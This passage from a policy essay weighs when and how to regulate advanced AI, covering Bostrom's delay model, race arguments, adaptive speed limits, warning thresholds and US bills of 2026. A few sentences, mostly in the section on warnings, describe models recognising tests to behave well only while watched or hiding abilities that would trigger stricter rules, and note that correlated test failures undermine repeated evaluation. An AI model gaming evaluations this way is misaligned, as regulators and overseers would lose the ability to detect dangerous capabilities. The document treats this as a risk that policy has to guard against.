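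On this view, heavy regulation does the most harm when AGI is far away. If AGI would normally take twenty years and the risk starts at 20%, the best policy in the model is to develop it as fast as possible and launch it 18.7 years ahead of schedule. This result assumes that a short burst of safety work at the end can replace early safety research. That assumption is dangerous if the final system is good at hiding its faults, or if nobody is willing to pause once it exists.

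Safety tests can also change how long the pause should be. When Bostrom adds them to the model, the best plan is to launch early if the system keeps passing and to wait if it keeps failing. In one case, tests lengthen the average wait from 3.9 to about 5 years and reduce the risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another, they shorten the wait by two years. The benefit depends on whether decision-makers are willing to act on a bad result, so a regulator with the power to stop a release may help make testing worthwhile.

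### Objections to Bostrom's argument

The most important objection is that the calculation leaves out future generations. Bostrom omits them deliberately, and says he would not necessarily endorse the result after considering everything else. But Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, worries that policymakers will take the result literally. Some readers on the forum where Bostrom posted the paper argued that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's future on a small chance of immortality.

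Including future generations can change the answer. McAleese (2022) explains in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* that delay allows more time to make AI safe but also leaves humanity exposed for longer to other threats that superintelligence might prevent, such as engineered pathogens. Delay tends to reduce the total risk if the danger from AI is high compared with these other threats. Suppose that the other threats have a 0.1% chance of ending humanity each year, and that only humanity's survival matters. If the risk from AI starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait is about 29 years, although few people would expect safety research to keep up that pace for so long.

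Besides their own lifespans, people alive today may also care about their grandchildren or humanity's survival, which the model does not count. Haggstrom doubts that many would accept even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for a chance to live to 1,000. He thinks developers should get the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before taking such a risk. Bostrom replies that governments spend far more on living people than on future ones. That is true, but it does not show that voters would accept a one-in-five chance of extinction.

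Bostrom is more convincing about how a pause could go wrong. A government that paused too early might find the public unwilling to pause again when it mattered. Development might move to less careful countries, or into military projects if the rules exempted them. Chips and algorithms could keep improving during the pause, so that AI advanced suddenly once the pause ended. A temporary pause could also become a permanent ban. Most of these problems get worse the longer a restriction lasts, so they are a strong argument against a general pause decades before AGI, but a much weaker one against requiring tests before a particular dangerous model is released.

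### Whether regulation gives up a national lead

Opponents of heavy regulation often warn that it would hand a country's lead to its rivals, which in American politics usually means China. Senator Ted Cruz said in 2025 that the United States should beat China by out-innovating it, without burdening developers with European-style rules. Dario Amodei of Anthropic told Congress in 2023 that an American pause would merely give power to adversaries, though by September 2026 he was calling for the whole industry to slow down.

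Abiri replies that this argument depends on three assumptions:

- A burst of unregulated speed creates a lasting lead.
- Safety rules slow developers down enough to matter.
- Getting there first improves a country's security more than careless development harms it.

The evidence against a lasting lead is fairly strong. On Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare models, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. The United States had about ten times as much AI computing power and received $109 billion in private AI investment in 2024, compared with China's $9.3 billion. However, similar scores on a public test do not mean two countries are equally close to transformative AI, and the figures are nearly two years old.

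The claim that good rules barely slow anyone down has weaker support. Abiri notes that a British scheme for testing financial products under supervision cut authorisation times by 40%, and that companies which completed it attracted 6.6 times as much investment as their peers. But those companies may already have been the most promising. Abiri also cites a survey in which 57% of institutional investors said clear rules would do most to help the market grow, but the survey was about digital assets such as cryptocurrencies, so it is weak evidence about AI.

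Abiri accepts that bad rules can be expensive. The Dodd-Frank Act, which the United States passed after the 2008 financial crisis, raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year, and 90% of small banks reported higher compliance costs. Large AI companies could probably absorb a similar burden more easily than their smaller competitors. Rules may also drive some companies abroad, and 43% of British technology founders in one survey said they were considering moving their headquarters. Many may never leave, and those who do may be looking for investors or skilled workers rather than looser rules.

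The more work remains, the more of its lead a country loses to regulation. If a country is one year ahead of its rivals and its rules make the remaining work take 20% longer, it will still finish about five months ahead when three years of work remain, but two years behind when fifteen years remain. Heavy regulation therefore seems riskier on a long timeline only if the country would otherwise have kept its lead for all fifteen years. Abiri's evidence suggests that rivals would have caught up long before then.

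Even a short lead could matter late in the project if AI began to improve itself. Abiri admits that sacrificing safety might be rational if a one-year lead were decisive, but argues that racing would more likely give adversaries the same dangerous abilities soon afterwards. Bostrom suggests that the leader could use a late lead to take precautions while staying ahead. A country that had lost its lead through years of early restrictions would not have that option.

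How much time a country loses to its rival by regulating also depends on what the rival does. China has required security assessments for public generative AI services since 2023, and Abiri reports that regulators held back Baidu's chatbot for about six months. If both countries adopted rules that stretched development by 20%, a one-year lead would grow to a little over 14 months, and neither would lose ground to the other. Matching rules are therefore most valuable on a long timeline, when a country regulating alone would lose the most time and there are still years left to negotiate.

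## Whether rules can be tightened later

People who disagree about timelines can often agree to start with light regulation and tighten it if evidence of danger appears. Developers lose little under this plan if transformative AI is decades away, and if it is close, the stricter rules are supposed to take effect before it arrives. The plan depends on someone noticing the danger early enough and on a government still being able to act by then.

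### How a law can provide for tightening

An adaptive rule gets stricter or looser by a set procedure as evidence arrives. One version ties developers' duties to what their models can do. Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence* describes a June 2026 bill under which the US Commerce Department would decide which capabilities make a model a significant risk. Developers of models with those capabilities would have seven days to report dangerous activity. Fist and colleagues suggest a similar approach to the automation of AI research. The government would set a danger level in advance, and companies that crossed it would get incentives to move resources from the riskiest research into safety work or into spreading existing AI.

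A law can also give officials a standby power, which places little burden on developers until officials use it. The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep the ability to stop their most powerful systems. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident.

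Scheduled reviews are weaker, because they guarantee only that someone looks at the rules. The July 2026 text of the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Lori Trahan has since revised, would have required a yearly review of the minimum standards for developers' safety plans. It would also have required a review every two years of the thresholds that determined which models and companies the law covered, but the official in charge could only have raised those thresholds, not lowered them. If better algorithms had let a small company build a dangerous model with less computation than the law specified, the official could not have extended the law to cover it.

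An expiry date can loosen restrictions or allow new ones, depending on what expires. Under the same text, a provisional emergency order against a model would lapse after at most 45 days. A final order would lapse after 90 unless the Commerce Secretary made a fresh finding of danger, so restrictions would loosen if nobody acted. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the draft preceding the bill would have blocked state laws on how companies build AI models for three years. If Congress did not renew the block, states could regulate again.

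These defaults matter because legislatures often do nothing. Suppose a legislature has only a 30% chance of being able to pass any AI law when a deadline comes. A rule that needs a new vote to tighten would then have at least a 70% chance of staying light, while a rule that tightens on that date unless legislators vote to stop it would have at least a 70% chance of tightening.

Agencies miss deadlines too. A bill from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler would require the National Security Agency (NSA) to review powerful models before release, normally within 30 days. But MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* notes that a developer could release its model if the government did not finish in time. That protects companies from delays, but dangerous models would be released if the agency had too few staff to review them in time.

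### A speed limit that moves with the evidence

*Technology Speed Limits*, by the economists Andrew Koh and Sivakorn Sanguanmoo, gives the most developed theoretical case for an adaptive rule. In their model, a company decides at each date how far to scale up a technology that may be good or bad for society, and it can never scale the technology back down. People learn about harms both through use, as in Gans's model, and as time passes, as in Acemoglu and Lensman's. Scaling up may lock in a dangerous technology, while waiting postpones the benefits. Some side effects appear only after a technology has been widely used for a long time.

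In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, a company shares in society's gains and losses but cares too much about the gains or too little about the losses. It also knows at least as much as the regulator, which can use taxes, subsidies or prohibitions. Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far the company may scale the technology by each date. The regulator sets the cap where it would stop if it controlled the technology itself, and moves the cap as evidence arrives. Below the cap, the company pays nothing and can scale as it chooses.

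In an example with invented numbers, a technology has a 20% chance of being dangerous and can run for two years, at a pilot scale of 1 or a full scale of 10. Each year, a safe technology brings a benefit equal to its scale, and a dangerous one does harm equal to three times its scale. The company receives the whole benefit but bears only a tenth of the harm. A one-year pilot would reveal whether the technology is safe.

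| Plan | Expected value to society | Expected value to the company |
|---|---|---|
| Full scale at once | 4.0 | 14.8 |
| Pilot, then full scale if safe | 7.6 | 8.7 |
| Nothing for a year, then full scale | 2.0 | 7.4 |

Without regulation, the company would go to full scale at once. The regulator should cap it at pilot scale for a year and lift the cap if the results are good. If a year of laboratory research could reveal the truth without a pilot, waiting would be worth 8 to society, and the best cap for the first year would be zero.

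The first of the paper's two theorems compares policies by their worst-case results across everything the company might have learned and every way its interests might differ from society's within the model's limits. If the company knows no more than the regulator, no policy can do better than the regulator making the decisions itself, and the speed limit achieves the same result. If the company knows more, society does at least as well. Suppose the company in the example has secretly learned the truth. If the technology is dangerous, the company would lose money even on the pilot, so it never starts, and the expected value to society rises from 7.6 to 8.8. If a company that underrates harm still chooses to hold back, holding back benefits society even more than it benefits the company.

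The second theorem, which assumes that the technology has a finite number of possible levels, is about whether the regulator will stick to the policy. Other policies can match the speed limit's guarantee by adding taxes or payments below the same cap, but at some point the regulator could replace any of them with a policy that is never worse and sometimes better. Of the policies with this guarantee, only the speed limit never gives the regulator this reason to change course. This property is useful for regulating AI because a legislature cannot bind its successors.

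The worst-case guarantee covers only uncertainty about the company. The regulator still needs an estimate of how likely the technology is to be dangerous, though a rough one may be enough. In the example, the pilot is the best plan if the chance of danger is anywhere from about 14% to 65%.

The model also has only one company, so it leaves out the pressure of a race and the possibility that a foreign rival ignores the cap. It assumes that the regulator can see how far the company has scaled the technology and can always enforce the cap. It leaves out companies that profit from the harm itself. On the other hand, Koh and Sanguanmoo show that their results still hold if a dangerous technology can become safe over time, for example through safety research, which is a reason to go slowly apart from learning.

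### Whether a real regulator could set the cap

Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where to set the limits, who should decide and how to enforce them. A regulator would first need something to measure. Training computation is fairly easy to count, but its link to danger weakens as methods improve. Capabilities are more closely tied to danger but harder to measure. A regulator could cap both, although developers would then have more to dispute.

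Congress is considering something similar. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft that would give new powers to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests AI models. CAISI could require companies to set and obey limits on how fast capabilities grow or on the resources that go into developing frontier models. It could also require a given level of human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

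On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed a simpler limit, under which companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successors (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, 2026). He also said that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, so at least one leading developer can tolerate delays of roughly this size. A fixed wait is easier to enforce than a moving cap, but its length doesn't depend on how the tests go.

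A workable version might combine the two. The regulator could allow development to advance by a set amount, then pause it until testers had examined the results. This would not be the theory's ideal cap, but the regulator could apply it without having to calculate that cap.

However, commenting on a similar proposal, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that a check before release is only as strong as CAISI's capacity to carry it out, and that CAISI would need enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier model. It adds that, because there are only about five frontier developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than building a private testing industry from nothing.

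### Whether the warning comes in time

Waiting to tighten a rule, like waiting to introduce one, is safe only if the warning comes early enough for officials to respond in time. Passing a law in advance shortens the time they need. An agency that already has trained staff and legal powers may need a month, while a legislature starting from nothing may need years.

The remaining lead time determines how low a threshold must be. Fist and colleagues report that AI capabilities are doubling every seven months in software development and every five months in cybersecurity. If those rates continued, a threshold at half the dangerous level would give seven months' warning in software development and five in cybersecurity. The table shows how low the threshold would have to be for different lead times, including the 63 months that the EU took to begin enforcing its rules for general-purpose models.

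| Time needed after the warning | Threshold if capabilities double every 7 months | Threshold if they double every 5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 91% of the dangerous level | 87% |
| 6 months | 55% | 44% |
| 18 months | 17% | 8% |
| 63 months | 0.2% | 0.02% |

A threshold at 0.02% of the dangerous level has no practical use, because AI would cross it long before anyone could tell whether the danger was real, so a government that needs five years to respond has to start without a warning. If automated research doubled the pace of progress, the 18-month threshold in the last column would fall from 8% to less than 1%. Gradual progress therefore helps this strategy more than a distant arrival date does, since a sudden leap after thirty years of slow progress would give very little warning.

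The measurements also have to be reliable. Common Dreams reports that employees of AI companies fear their newest models are learning to trick the people who oversee them. A model that recognised a test could behave well only during the test, or hide an ability that would trigger stricter rules.

Repeating the tests may not solve this. If each test has a 30% chance of missing a dangerous model, three independent tests would all miss it less than 3% of the time. But if they all fail for the same reason, such as the model recognising that it is being tested, the chance is still 30%. A threshold should therefore also draw on other evidence, such as real incidents and the share of a company's research done by AI. According to Rep. Whitesides's office, another House bill would have CAISI track how well AI systems develop later models on their own.

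Incidents are harder to fake than test results, but a law can still define them badly. Rep. Lieu's office presents the AI Kill Switch Act as a response to OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, among other events. Yet Broadband Breakfast points out that the bill counts only incidents that happen outside structured testing and involve systems that companies offer to others. The attack began inside a test of an unreleased model, so the bill might not have covered it.

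Some powers are designed for use only when danger is imminent, which can be too late. Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could restrict a model only after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk", defined as a present or impending danger of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that supports independent testing of AI, welcomed the bill but wanted the government to be able to make companies fix known gaps earlier. An emergency power is a good last resort, but it does not replace rules that can be tightened before the danger is imminent.

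### Whether the law can still pass

A clear warning helps only if someone can act on it. Callander (2025), in *Regulating AI*, describes regulation as a race between policymakers, who are learning what rules to write, and an industry that is gaining the power to stop them. Wider use of AI helps policymakers learn, but it also makes the industry larger and therefore more politically influential.

Callander argues that by the time policymakers know the right rule for AI, the industry may be strong enough to block it. Elected officials need votes, and an industry can deliver them through its workers and suppliers, through campaign money and through a message that the public likes, especially if its jobs are in electorally important places. The crypto industry used its companies' enormous market values to become the largest political contributor in the 2024 US elections.

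Early companies can also lobby for standards that favor their own technical approach over those of later companies. Newcomers may then copy the established approach to avoid a political fight, which could leave safer designs unexplored.

One remedy is to give a new agency authority over AI before the industry becomes powerful. The US Senate's 60-vote requirement makes it hard to create an agency, but it equally protects an existing one from a hostile majority. Callander asks how different finance might look if Congress had created its consumer protection bureau before the abuses of the 2000s rather than after. The industry could still capture the agency, so it matters which agency gets the power and whom it employs. Callander also suggests separating the parts of the industry with the most money from those with the most jobs and public sympathy.

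If Callander is right, a long timeline gives the industry more years to gain influence. Someone who expects transformative AI in 2045 would then have a reason to establish regulatory powers early, even if they didn't want regulators to start using them for another decade.

But 2026 showed that support for regulation can grow faster than the industry's resistance. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a "remarkable shift" in the debate after Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April, particularly among officials who had dismissed the risks for months. More bills followed the attack on Hugging Face. In September, the heads of four leading developers backed a slowdown. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll that month said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice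 of candidate.

The bills also changed. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers in areas such as safety disclosure and incident reporting. By early December, none of the three main proposals would override stronger state laws.

This weakens the prediction that delay always makes regulation harder, but public support has not yet produced a federal law. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that President Trump called the idea that AI will take over the world a "hoax". Lau and colleagues put the incoming Democratic majorities at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. Even if every Democrat voted for a bill, it would need four Republican votes to reach 60 in the Senate, and overriding a veto would take 11 Republican senators and about 30 House Republicans.

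The industry is also shaping the bills. In October, CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reported on a draft under which the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to halt a dangerous model. In a comment that Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, Bullock called the draft "pretty reasonable" but said it was weaker than the FRONTIER Act in two main ways: the regulator's power to write new rules and its emergency powers. These powers would let a government tighten the law later. Bullock acknowledged that Anthropic might have an innocent reason to limit them, since a president could abuse them against a company he disliked. Callander's theory would also predict these limits.

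Developers do not all want the same law, and Callander thinks a divided industry is easier to regulate. Amodei's November proposal also went further than Anthropic's October draft on the pace of development. But the industry's influence may outlast the public's attention, which tends to follow incidents. It would be risky to pass a weak law now and count on the support of late 2026 lasting until a stronger one is needed.

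### What current laws and bills hold in reserve

The next table compares the main designs as they stood in early December 2026.

| Design | Status | Ordinary duties | Powers in reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Enforceable since August 2026 | Developers of the most advanced models must notify the Commission and reduce risks | Access to models, corrective orders and fines |
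| US executive order of June 2026 | In force | Voluntary government access for up to 30 days before release | None for blocking a release, though officials have used export controls |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill under revision | Safety plans, audits and independent assessments | Emergency orders (45 or 90 days in the July text) |
| MONITOR Act | Bill | Approval before release | Refusal of approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies and binding safety standards | Emergency halts and limits on the growth of capabilities |

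The EU's AI Act comes closest to the compromise of starting light and holding stronger powers in reserve. It does not require a licence for each new model, but the Commission can investigate and order changes without asking legislators for a new law. The main limit on these powers may be how many staff the Commission has to use them.

The US executive order was meant to be light-touch. A draft asked for 90 days' access to new models, but the final version cut that to 30, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The NSA sets a secret capability threshold for which models qualify.

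In practice, the government tightened its approach within ten days by using export controls against Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* reports that Anthropic may have had as little as 90 minutes to comply, and that the terms for lifting the restrictions came out of private negotiations. Lee (2026) reported in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* that by the end of June, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was also waiting for government approval. Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that the framework the order called for was still unpublished in mid-October.

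The Atlantic Council warns that a later administration can undo executive measures as easily as this one made them. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would have made its own emergency procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could no longer have used export controls for this purpose, and companies would have had a hearing and the right to go to court.

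The administration has since added a voluntary accord, which Trump calls "morally binding", according to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December the signatories, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, agreed to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. The accord is faster than any of the bills, but companies could also abandon it quickly.

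The MONITOR Act requires approval from the start, so it would not depend on a warning arriving early enough to tighten the rules later. But developers would face heavy regulation for decades if transformative AI were far away. The revised FRONTIER Act is the lightest of the three bills and sets no binding federal safety standards. Trahan has been adding disclosure and audit duties for AI that helps build new models.

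Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the bills. It is also the only one with formal backing from both parties, though just one Republican supports it. Its emergency powers would start almost at once, but most of its other measures would take 18 months to start. If advanced AI has a constant yearly chance of arriving, the chance that it arrives during those 18 months is 8% with a 12-year median and 29% with a 3-year median. Congress could reduce the risk of being unprepared by paying CAISI to hire evaluators and develop tests now, before choosing between the bills.
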